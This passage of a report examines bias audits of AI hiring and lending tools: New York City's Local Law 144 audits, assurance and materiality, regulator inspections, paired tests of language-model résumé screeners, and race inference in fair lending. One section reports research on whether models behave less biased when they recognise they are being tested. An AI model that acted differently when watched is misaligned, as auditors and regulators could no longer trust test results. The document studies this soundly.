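2. The company submits documents to show that it meets each criterion, and the auditor forms a first opinion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation.
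4. The auditor publishes the result for each criterion, the overall result and a formal opinion.
5. The system receives a certificate stating whether it passed.

This kind of audit opinion depends on its criteria. An auditor must be able to decide whether a company meets each one using evidence they can realistically get, and meeting all of them must be enough to count as compliance. The criteria must also be public and the same for everyone. Lam and colleagues add that auditors need standard training and accreditation, though they admit that most auditors still learn on the job.

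The criteria for Local Law 144 came from a list of the decisions a company makes when it calculates an impact ratio. The company has to define the tool, choose a dataset, obtain data on people's race and sex, and decide what counts as selection, and each of these decisions became a criterion. An auditor can then ask, for instance, whether the company should have counted interviews or job offers as selection.

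The law does not mention the other two groups of criteria, on governance and risk assessment. Lam and colleagues argue that a bias test is unreliable if the company has not thought about what could go wrong. They imagine a tool that lists candidates over several pages, with recruiters mostly contacting people on the first page. In a good risk assessment, the company would notice this, and the auditor could then check whether the bias test accounted for it. The argument is persuasive, and in HackerRank's case a similar exercise might have raised the problem of false accusations. The public summary does not include the risk assessment's contents.

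An auditor could instead test the system directly, as the Northeastern team partly did at pymetrics. Lam and colleagues accept that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. They still prefer to check the company's own test, because this is cheaper and an auditor who designs a test may not judge it impartially. The second reason is rather weak, because an auditor who reruns the company's test on the company's data is still checking someone else's work.

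### Assurance and materiality

BABL AI says it obtained "reasonable assurance", a term from financial auditing. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past accounts, distinguishes reasonable assurance from limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states an opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports only whether anything suggested a material error. The standard sets no numerical level for either risk.

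Neither level means much until the reader knows what claim the auditor checked. Here are two claims that HackerRank might make:

| Claim | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| "We calculated our impact ratios as the criteria require" | The auditor noticed nothing to suggest that the ratios are wrong | The auditor concludes that the ratios are right |
| "We flag no group more than 1.25 times as often as another" | The auditor noticed nothing to suggest a larger disparity | The auditor concludes that there is no larger disparity |

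BABL AI's opinion is close to the first claim with reasonable assurance. HackerRank could not make the second claim on its own figures.

An auditor promises only that there is no *material* misstatement, not that every number is right. BABL AI counts an error as material if it could reasonably be expected to influence stakeholders' decisions. For impact ratios, materiality depends on more than the size of the error. Printing 0.866 instead of 0.886 would probably not change anyone's decision, but an error of the same size that turned 0.79 into 0.81 could lead an employer to keep a tool it would otherwise have dropped. The swapped labels do not change the verdict, but they would matter to anyone who wanted to know how the tool treats Asian candidates.

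HackerRank could have passed with a ratio of 0.5 if it had reported the ratio correctly and justified it, because a large disparity is not itself a misstatement. BABL AI's 2024 definition required a justification to be a compelling reason with "normative force", which an explanation alone would not provide. Its 2025 criteria require a justification "explaining potential contributing factors", which sounds easier to supply.

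The narrow claim also explains how BABL AI could warn about poor data and still give a clean opinion. Under IAASB's standard, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. But BABL AI was judging whether HackerRank's test met the criteria, and the criteria allow inferred labels. An auditor asked whether the software treats groups equally would have found it much harder to give a clean opinion on the same data.

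(BABL AI writes that its report follows the IAASB standard's guidelines on assurance reports "where applicable". Auditors may not claim to comply with the standard unless they meet all its relevant requirements, including those on quality control. BABL AI's wording stops short of that claim, a distinction most readers would miss.)

### The same verdict on very different evidence

BABL AI has used nearly the same letter for other tools. On the day it signed the plagiarism opinion, it also passed HackerRank's webcam monitor in its *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (2024). It passed two products from Harver, pymetrics' owner, one in an opinion attached to pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* and the other in its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025). In its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026), it passed software from Eightfold that interviews job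 candidates.

| Tool | Date of opinion | Evidence on race | Emphasis of matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerRank plagiarism detector | July 2024 | About 5,200 candidates, race guessed from names | Yes |
| HackerRank webcam monitor | July 2024 | Public photographs of faces | Yes |
| Harver Soft Skills Platform | July 2025 | About 157,000 applicants | No |
| Harver Platform | November 2025 | 271 applicants | No |
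| Eightfold AI Interviewer | June 2026 | 1,666 interviews with simulated candidates | Yes |

The common format makes the audits easier to compare, a benefit Lam and colleagues claim for their method, but the overall result does not help with this because it was "PASS" each time.

HackerRank's webcam monitor mainly flags candidates when it cannot find a face. HackerRank tested it on FairFace, a public collection of face photographs, and the software found a face every time, so every group scored 1.000. Researchers collected these photographs because they show faces, so detecting a face in them is easier than detecting a candidate in a dark room with a cheap webcam. The monitor can also flag a session in which two different people appear at different times, and a test on single photographs cannot show whether it mistakes one person for two. The posted page gives HackerRank's choice of data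 a "PASS", but the note underneath explains a different grade, "Minor Qualification", which is for evidence that is barely sufficient. The original grade may be missing from HackerRank's copy.

The smaller Harver audit has only 12 Asian applicants. The tool recommended them all, so every other group's rate was compared with theirs. If it had rejected one of them, the ratio for Black applicants would have risen from 0.85 to 0.92. The tool recommends people at or above the 46th percentile, which should be about 54% of a typical population, but it recommended 88% of the applicants in this audit. The applicants were evidently not typical of the population Harver used to set the percentile. BABL AI required Harver to justify its data as representative but did not publish the justification, and it added no emphasis of matter.

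Eightfold had too little data on race, so it told a language model to play job candidates with personalities such as "competent", "anxious" and "evasive". Only the candidate's name indicated race. Like a paired test, this could reveal whether the software marks people down for their names. It is weak evidence about disparate impact, because real groups of applicants may also differ in accent, education or interview style. BABL AI warned that real interviews might turn out differently.

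Eightfold also appears to have departed from the city's formula. The city counts only people who score *above* the median, and BABL AI's 2024 criteria required companies to do the same. The 2026 criteria only require a company to define the rate it used, and Eightfold counted everyone who scored *at or above* the median. About 75% of the real candidates in its comparison by sex did, so many of them probably had exactly the median score. Excluding those candidates from the count, as the city's formula does, could change the ratios.

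Readers can find most of these problems only because BABL AI publishes its criteria and caveats, which is more than many auditors in New York do. Clients do not always repeat the caveats. In the summary it placed before the audit opinion, pymetrics calls the tools "fair and unbiased", although BABL AI had again declined to certify that.

### The limits Lam and colleagues acknowledge

Lam and colleagues acknowledge that a criterion audit can be no better than the law behind it, and that it may become a checklist exercise if the law is too narrow. Companies could also study the public criteria and game them. Bias auditors have no equivalent of the four recognised types of opinion in financial auditing, each with a defined meaning, so even a pass or fail is hard to interpret.

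Lam and colleagues also describe opinion shopping, in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to pass it. Little stops an auditor from making its audits easy to pass to win clients, and an auditor that adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires takes a business risk. This warning applies to BABL AI too, and Lam and colleagues disclose that their employer benefits if more companies commission audits.

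BABL AI's *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, a case study on the UK government's website, gives two more reasons for caution. The firm questions prospective clients before an audit and gives guidance to those that are not ready. Its auditors can fail a tool or ask for minor fixes, but this screening should make fails rare, which may partly explain why Gerchick and colleagues found none. BABL AI also admits that companies can lie, hide problems or alter test results in ways it cannot detect.

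### What financial auditors have that bias auditors lack

Lam and colleagues say their method needs regulators and other bodies to oversee auditors, and that this system is not yet fully developed. US auditors of public companies must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which can revoke their registration. In November 2026 it did so to 97 firms, its largest mass revocation (O'Bannon, 2026, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*). New York City does not license bias auditors, so it cannot remove them in this way.

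The PCAOB also inspects auditors' work, every year for firms with at least 100 public-company clients and at least every three years for those with fewer. Its main measure is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The figures below come from PCAOB (2025) and Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025).

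| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Four largest firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |

The rate for the four largest firms then fell to 8% in 2025, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports improvement across a broad range of firms that year. Ernst & Young, whose rate dropped from 37% to 5% in two years, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Public inspection results may well have encouraged that spending.

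This is still weak evidence that inspections raise quality. Deficiency rates had risen for three years under the same system. The PCAOB picks most of the audits it inspects based on risk rather than at random, so the sample changes from year to year, and there is no comparison group of uninspected firms. Auditors of brokerage firms, whom the PCAOB also inspects, did much worse. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that 66% of their inspected audits had faults in 2025.

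The latest improvement may not be real either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the existing trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025. The Securities and Exchange Commission had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and the post suggests that someone removed findings from the inspectors' drafts. It acknowledges that this is speculation, because the process is confidential. Doubts about the PCAOB's independence make its inspections harder for the public to trust, just as doubts about an auditor's independence do for its audits.

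A deficient audit also does not mean that the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* counts one restatement among the 312 audits reviewed in 2025. The center represents the audit industry, and a company restates its accounts only if someone finds the error. Still, the distinction between a deficient audit and wrong accounts is fair, and it would apply to bias audits too, since a poor audit can reach the right answer about a tool.

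None of these figures separates the effect of inspection from the effects of registration or legal liability. Lam and colleagues list liability for false assurance as a possible safeguard of independence, but worry that auditors without standard practices could face such claims unfairly. BABL AI lists lower liability for auditors as an advantage of its method, which makes sense because an auditor who only confirms that a company followed certain criteria promises much less than one who calls the tool fair.

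Inspection would at least help with the errors in HackerRank's tables. A regulator with access to BABL AI's working papers could check whether the errors were in the version Brown signed, and whether BABL AI had enough evidence that the guessed labels were accurate.

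## Language models as résumé screeners, where different tests give different verdicts

New York City's auditors compare groups of real applicants, so a gap may come from the tool or from differences between the applicants. A paired test rules out differences between applicants, because the applications differ only in a name or another signal of race or sex. Anyone with an account can run one on a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, without permission from an employer or a vendor. Many researchers have done so, and some found that models favored white or male candidates, while others found that they favored Black or female ones. One of the most careful tests, from September 2026, found no preference reliably distinguishable from chance.

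### From job advertisements to prompts

Social scientists have run paired tests on people for at least fifty years. In the best-known one, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Those with typically white names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 big companies, and found a gap of 1.6 points within the same employer and occupation.

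Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, adapted the method to language models. Their test had five steps:

1. They obtained 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a transcript of interview answers.
2. They chose signals: twenty full names for each of eight combinations of race and sex, with matching titles and pronouns. Because a college can also signal race, they replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar universities, picked at random.
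3. They made eight versions of every application and asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex. In most cases, more than 90% of the answers matched the intended group.
4. They wrote a prompt that described the job and asked the model to summarise the candidate and then give a hiring score from 1 to 5.
5. They compared the average scores of the eight groups. Every group had the same applications, so only the signals could explain a consistent difference.

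Gao and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 whether to advance each candidate in 24,024 pairs of profiles, with one white name and one Black name in each pair. The model gave both profiles the same answer in about 94% of pairs. It advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, so the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. This gap comes entirely from the pairs with different answers, so a paired test depends heavily on borderline candidates.

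### Three tests from 2024

In a test published in March 2024, Bloomberg's journalists had GPT-4 write eight nearly identical résumés for each of four jobs. They gave each résumé a name from a different group, shuffled the résumés, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rank them. FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024) quotes their conclusion that GPT-3.5 favoured some groups enough to "fail benchmarks used to assess job discrimination". The favoured groups differed by job. Black women's names ranked first for the software engineering job 11% of the time, when an equal share would have been 12.5%, and men's names rarely ranked first for the HR job.

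Lerner, in *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, objected that the journalists had not tested for statistical significance. Lerner writes for interviewing.io, a company that sells practice interviews and refers strong performers to employers. Of the eight combinations of model and job, all but GPT-3.5's rankings of financial analysts and HR specialists were consistent with chance. The objection is good because, with eight groups and 1,000 rankings, even a program that ranked at random would fail the four-fifths rule about two times in three. But Lerner's headline that ChatGPT "isn't racist" goes too far, because a larger sample might have revealed a bias that 1,000 rankings missed, as Lerner concedes in a footnote.

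One of Bloomberg's figures doesn't fit Lerner's result. Bloomberg reported that Black women ranked first 11% of the time, 36% less often than the best group. The best group would then have ranked first about 17% of the time, too often to be chance. If the best group's rate was instead 36% higher than 11%, or 15%, the two accounts agree. Lerner also gives two different p-values for GPT-4 and software engineers, though neither is significant. Readers can settle such questions because Bloomberg's *Analyzing OpenAI's GPT for Racial and Gender Bias* (2024) contains the names, résumés, rankings and code.

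In October 2024, the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* reported significant racial and gender bias in three more models. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan had tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can find the résumés most similar to a job description. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models favoured women's names in only 11% of cases.

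Gaebler and colleagues found that the eight models they tested generally scored women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. GPT-3.5 was among them, so the same family of models looked biased against Black candidates for some jobs in Bloomberg's test and in their favour in this one.

### Later studies

Newer and often larger studies have not resolved the disagreement. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview a candidate, first with a bare prompt and then with details about a real company. Gao and colleagues asked the same yes-or-no question of models released over three years. Keita and colleagues asked models to estimate a salary. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked for a score, a decision and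 a ranking.

| Study | Models | Applications | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Eight available in April 2024 | 801 real applications, eight versions each | Moderately higher scores for women and minorities |
| Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models | 111 real IT résumés | Gaps near zero with a bare prompt, but up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates with company details |
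| Gao and colleagues | 14 released from 2023 to 2026 | 24,024 pairs of invented profiles | 2.1 points in favour of white names in the 2023 model, then anything from no clear gap to 3.0 points in favour of Black names |
| Keita and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral | 2,484 public résumés, 12 versions each | Salary estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and two open models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 | 12 invented profiles with 40 names | No gap that survives correction for the number of comparisons |

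The salary gap reflects more than the candidates' names. Keita and colleagues also described the men in words such as "technical" and the women in words such as "understanding", because real résumés and references often differ in this way. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, they gave both sexes the same descriptions. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior HR expert. The descriptions affected the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. An employer would want to know about both effects, but only the effect of name, title and pronouns is disparate treatment in the usual sense.

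Vohra and Ravikiran's null result is more informative than most because they measured what their test could detect. They planted artificial gaps in some rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. They estimated a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish smaller gaps from zero. In hiring, Black names scored slightly higher than white names, by about 0.04 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off that 10% of white-named candidates reach would admit 10.7% of Black-named candidates, an impact ratio of 0.93.

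But their yes-or-no test may have included few borderline candidates. It compared 600 answers about Black-named candidates with 600 about white-named ones. If the applications had been unrelated, the standard error of the difference would have been nearly 3 percentage points, but it was 0.17. An error that small means changing the name almost never changed the decision. The test used only twelve profiles, and most were probably easy to accept or reject, whereas a real employer has many borderline candidates.

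Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment with six models and 98 occupations in which the average gap between men and women was close to zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and at an advantage in some female-dominated ones. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé summaries, similarly reports that the models' sensitivity to names was concentrated in certain job families. A test of one occupation, such as Gaebler and colleagues' test of teachers or Karvonen and Marks's test of IT workers, may therefore be weak evidence about others.

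### Explanations that researchers have tested

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) proposes that much of the disagreement comes from the format of the question. When 14 models judged requests for charity one at a time, they gave minority claimants higher scores, but when they compared requests side by side, they ranked some minority groups lower. Nghiem and colleagues (2024), cited by Lukk, found a similar contradiction in hiring, where two models preferred women when choosing among candidates but assigned them lower salaries.

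Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage, and did not find it in any of them. This is good evidence against the format explanation for current models in hiring, except that they let the models rank candidates as equal, whereas earlier tests forced a choice. Forcing a model to choose between identical résumés could still produce a preference that does not appear when ties are allowed.

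However, ranking introduces a position effect. The candidate listed first gained about 0.11 places, whoever it was. This effect was about twice the largest demographic effect, but the margin of error on the difference includes zero. Vohra and Ravikiran's conclusion that audit verdicts reflect the audit's construction more than demographic bias is therefore stronger than their data support. Testers can prevent the position effect by shuffling the candidates, as Bloomberg did.

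Realistic detail had a larger effect. Karvonen and Marks began with prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate, and gaps by race were under 2 points. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when the details were about Meta. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when they were instructed to accept only the top 10%.

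Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gap, so they removed it. The gap stayed about the same size, which makes that explanation unlikely. They did not find the cause. Every prompt included an instruction against discrimination, so the gap could still be a reaction to that instruction. Because Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, their null result doesn't contradict this finding.

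Other changes to the prompt mattered little. Gaebler and colleagues reworded their instructions, left out the interviews, and replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. After each change, GPT-3.5 still gave women and minorities higher scores. Nobody can yet predict which details will change the result.

The choice of model matters too. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models the same prompt and profiles, and the direction of the gap varied between them. They interpret this as a change between generations, because the 2023 model, GPT-3.5, favoured white and male names and none of the later ones significantly did. But they tested only one model from 2023. Gaebler and colleagues tested several from that year and generally found higher scores for minorities, and Lukk lists another study in which Claude 2.0, also from 2023, favoured women and minorities. The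 preference for white and male names may therefore be specific to GPT-3.5 rather than typical of its generation.

Gaebler and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 from January 2024, while Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023. One team also asked the model for a summary followed by a score, while the other asked for a single word. Either difference could explain why their results point in opposite directions, and a researcher could find out by giving both tasks to both versions.

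### Explanations that are still guesses

Names may signal class as well as race. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), an analysis of a field experiment with 76 first names, found that race and sex largely accounted for how often employers responded to each name, but acknowledges that other features of the names could be the real cause. Language models may also associate names with class. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, asked models what names conveyed and found that perceived social status closely tracked race. None of these studies separates class from race. That would require names that signal different classes within the same race, which may be hard to find.

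There is good evidence that the way a test signals race can affect its result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement, then asked three models for medical, legal and salary advice. GPT-5.2 appeared to give Black users more positive answers to legal questions with some signals and less positive answers with others. The models were giving advice rather than screening job applicants, so it is unclear whether the choice of signal explains the conflicting results of the hiring studies.

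Another possible explanation is that models show less bias when they recognise a test. A prompt with four identical résumés under four different names is an obvious one. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to say in their own words what such a prompt was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, and they ranked all the candidates equal in every case. But they did exactly the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Equal ranks are also the right answer for identical résumés, so they don't show that the models were hiding a preference.

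Lukk's charity test gives the idea some support. When models divided $10,000 among claimants, the racial gap was $36 if the requests were identical except for the name and $121 if their content varied. The larger gap could mean that the models didn't detect the test when the content varied. It could also mean that identical requests give models no reason to split the money unequally.

The cut-off for success could also affect the result. Gaebler and colleagues calculated impact ratios for the unaltered applications too. When only a score of 5 counted as success, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants. When a score of 4 was enough, white applicants did better, and at 3 there was hardly any difference. The margins of error were wide, and real applicants may differ in their qualifications, so these results illustrate how a cut-off could reverse a finding but don't establish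 that it did.

### Whether a paired test measures discrimination in use

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines the validity of an assessment as how faithfully it represents the real phenomenon. A hiring test is valid in this sense to the extent that a gap in its results corresponds to discrimination when an employer uses the tool. The studies above are weak on this point because the researchers wrote the prompts. A commercial screening product adds its own instructions, job description and cut-off, and Karvonen and Marks showed how much such details can change the results.

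A name test can also miss discrimination that does not depend on names. A tool that deletes every name before scoring would pass perfectly, yet it might still mark down people who attended certain colleges or described their work in certain ways. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signals from the real applications, and the impact ratios hardly changed. Software could still predict race and sex quite accurately from what was left. In the experiment that Bot Mutiny describes, a program identified the intended sex of AI-written résumés 81% of the time after the researchers removed direct references to sex.

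Auditors also need to check whether models recognise the race an application is meant to signal. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the race of candidates in 504 of their applications. The models recognised the Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arab versions almost every time, but the white ones only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Comparing "white" with "Black" candidates in this study is therefore closer to comparing candidates whose race is unclear with Black ones. Errors in reference data can also mislead an audit. Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, found that an apparent gap between rural and urban speakers in speech recognition vanished once they corrected the human transcripts.

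Records of real use solve some of these problems. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (July 2026) reported that a hiring platform had disadvantaged Black and Asian applicants. The report is based on Bommasani and colleagues' analysis of pymetrics, which is neither a paired test nor a study of language models. Besides its results for Black applicants, the analysis found that 14.7% of applications from Asian applicants went to positions with adverse impact against them. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) reports that about 29,000 more of their applications would have advanced if Asian applicants had been selected at the same rate as the most selected group for each position.

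PYMNTS calls the applicants who lost out "qualified", but comparing selection rates cannot establish that they were. Real records show what employers did, but they don't separate the tool's behaviour from differences between applicants. A paired test does separate them, but the situation it tests may never occur in practice. An auditor with access to a vendor's system could avoid both problems by running altered copies of real applications through the actual product.

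An audit's result might not last if the tool learns from experience. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a game in which language models assigned candidates from four invented ethnic groups to jobs and learned whether each hire had succeeded. All the groups were equally capable, but the models developed biases against some of them, and were more prone to this than people. Because the biases formed during the game, a paired test before the first hire would not have found them.

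### Whether a repeat gives the same answer

Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so testers have to separate real gaps from this noise. Morla and colleagues compared scores for six groups and measured noise as the difference between two identical runs. In an early draft, the gap between the highest and lowest groups was about 2.4 times the noise, which they took for substantial bias. But six numbers naturally spread out more than two do. If all the groups are treated alike and the noise follows a bell curve, the average ratio is already 2.25. After they corrected the error, only small effects remained in hiring, with white men's names scoring lowest.

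Vohra and Ravikiran found a different mistake in their own work. Rewording the prompt seemed to lower the scores of Black names by 0.32 points, but in that part of the test the Black names were on weaker applications. When they compared comparable applications, the effect of the wording was 0.01 points. Both teams reported their errors in detail, and other studies probably contain similar errors that nobody has noticed. Wilson, Kang and colleagues reviewed research on the fairness of hiring tools and found that 75% of results had no estimate of variability. Without one, it is hard to judge whether a different result in a repeat study contradicts the first or is just noise.

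Model updates make audits even harder to repeat. In Gao and colleagues' test, OpenAI's models favoured white names by 2.1 points (May 2023), then Black names by 0.6 points (July 2024), and then showed no clear gap (March 2026). The first change took 14 months. Local Law 144 lets an employer rely on an audit for a year, and the records behind it may be older, so an audit could easily describe a model that the vendor has already replaced. Research has the same problem. Keita and colleagues' study appeared in November 2026 and still includes GPT-3.5.

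An expiry date is therefore a poor safeguard for tools built on language models. A better rule would require a new paired test whenever the vendor changes the model or the prompt. This need not cost much, since Morla and colleagues run their test for less than $10 per model. They keep some of its profiles secret because a vendor could tune its product to pass a test that never changes.

For anyone else to repeat a test, the report has to disclose:

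- The exact version of the model, the service that ran it and the dates of the requests. "GPT-3.5" is not enough.
- The settings, including whether the model reasoned before answering. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on for two models, the score advantage of Black names fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points.
- The full text of every prompt, with any instruction against discrimination.
- The résumés, the names and other signals, how the tester combined them, and the order in which the model saw them.
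- Every answer, including failed requests and retries.
- How many comparisons the tester planned, which ones came later, and the smallest gap the test could detect.

Bloomberg released most or all of this, as did Vohra and Ravikiran. A commercial auditor may find it harder, because the vendor may regard its prompts as trade secrets. The auditor could still publish the test applications and the answers, and deposit the prompts with a regulator. Once a company withdraws a model that only it can run, other people can recheck the calculations but cannot repeat the test, so the original answers are worth keeping in full.

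## Lending, where examiners inspect the testing

Unlike public language models, most lending models run inside banks, where outsiders cannot test them. Government examiners can, and they also inspect the bank's own tests for discrimination. US law has prohibited lenders from discriminating for about fifty years, and lenders have used scoring models to decide who gets credit for most of that time. Their fair lending programmes, the teams and procedures that keep them within the law, are therefore probably the longest-running effort to test algorithms for bias.

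Little was known about how these programmes work until *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 35 people involved in them: 11 engineers, seven lawyers, seven regulators and ten people from outside firms such as vendors. A few had held more than one of these roles. The main law governing the programmes is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which covers all consumer credit. Regulation B, now written by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets out the details. At the time of the interviews, lenders had to avoid both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

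### From a risk rating to a fairer model

A lender usually starts by rating each model's risk. Models that approve loans or set prices get the most thorough tests, and models that affect customers less directly get a lighter review.

The fair lending team then checks the model's variables for protected characteristics and obvious stand-ins for them. It also asks whether each variable has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness and tests statistically whether any correlates strongly with race or sex. Some lenders keep color-coded lists of variables. Red variables are banned, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible link to credit. This review is meant to prevent disparate treatment, but it can miss combinations of harmless-looking variables that reveal a person's race.

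For the riskiest models, the team measures disparities. Common measures are the impact ratio and the difference between groups' average scores in standard deviations. One bank instead compares each group's predicted default rate with its past rate, and considers the model low-risk if the predicted gap between groups is no wider than the past one. This test resembles the one Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, and a model can pass it while approving far fewer Black applicants than white ones.

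If they find a disparity they consider too large, many lenders search for a less discriminatory model of similar accuracy. Most participants described "drop-one" analysis, in which the team removes one variable, retrains the model, checks the disparity and accuracy, and repeats this for the next. This can work for a short scorecard, but in a model with hundreds of variables, the others can often make up for the missing one, so the disparity hardly changes. A few lenders build thousands of candidate models with different designs and pick the one with the smallest disparity among those that perform within 1% or 2% of the original.

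### Guessing race from a surname and an address

Lenders need to know applicants' race to run these tests, but Regulation B generally forbids them to ask, except for mortgages. They may invite applicants to volunteer the information for compliance testing, but seldom do. Instead, they rely on demographic inference, which New York City forbids its hiring auditors to use. The CFPB, which regulates lending, also used inference and published its method in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014).

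The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two sets of census figures: the racial mix of people with a given surname, and where people of each race live. For each race *k*, let $n_k$ be the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to that race, and $h_k$ the share of all US adults of that race who live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Then

$$\text{probability that the applicant is of race } j = \frac{n_j h_j}{\sum_k n_k h_k}$$

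The lender multiplies the two shares for each race, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In the 2000 census, 73.6% of people named Smith were white and 22.2% were Black, according to Edgeworth Economics' *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race* (2016). Suppose an applicant named Smith lives in a neighbourhood where half the adults are white and half are Black. White people made up 67% of US adults in 2010 and Black people 12%, so a randomly chosen Black adult is about 5.6 times as likely to live there as a randomly chosen white adult. Multiplying 22.2 by 5.6 gives 124 for Black, compared with 73.6 for white. The probability that the applicant is Black is therefore 124 / (124 + 73.6), or 63%.

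| What the lender knows | Probability that Smith is Black |
|---|---|
| Surname only | 22% |
| Neighbourhood 10% Black, 90% white | 16% |
| Neighbourhood 50% Black, 50% white | 63% |
| Neighbourhood 90% Black, 10% white | 94% |

The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives. This assumption fails when relatives live near one another.

The CFPB tested the method on 190,435 mortgage applications for which it knew the applicant's reported race. It had first dropped 12% of the sample, almost always because the applicant's surname was not on the census list. When one applicant was Black and the other was not, the method gave the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black 95% of the time. The equivalent figure for American Indians was only 68%, and random guessing would achieve 50%.

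Results get worse when a lender turns the probabilities into labels. Some lenders count people as Hispanic only if their probability of being Hispanic is at least 80%. In the CFPB's sample, 11,073 people reported being Hispanic, but that rule labels only 8,314 people as Hispanic. Of those 8,314, 1,084 were not Hispanic, so the rule correctly labels only 65% of the Hispanic people in the sample. The CFPB used the probabilities directly.

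### How the errors distort a measured gap

A lender's auditor mostly wants to measure the gap between groups, and may not care whether each applicant's label is right. Random labeling errors would usually make the gap look smaller, as with HackerRank's guessed labels. But the errors here depend on where applicants live, which also affects whether they get a loan.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows how inferring people's group from their neighbourhood can exaggerate a disparity. Its example has two neighbourhoods of 100 people. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who labels people by the majority group in their neighbourhood will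 count everyone approved as A and everyone rejected as B, and report a gap of 100 points.

Counting each resident of the rich neighbourhood as 70% A and 30% B would give the right answer here. It fails with other lenders. Suppose the neighbourhoods are the same, but the auditor sees approval rates of 74% in the first and 66% in the second. Three common approaches give three different gaps:

| How the auditor handles unknown group membership | Measured gap |
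|---|---|
| Labels everyone by their neighbourhood's majority | 8 points |
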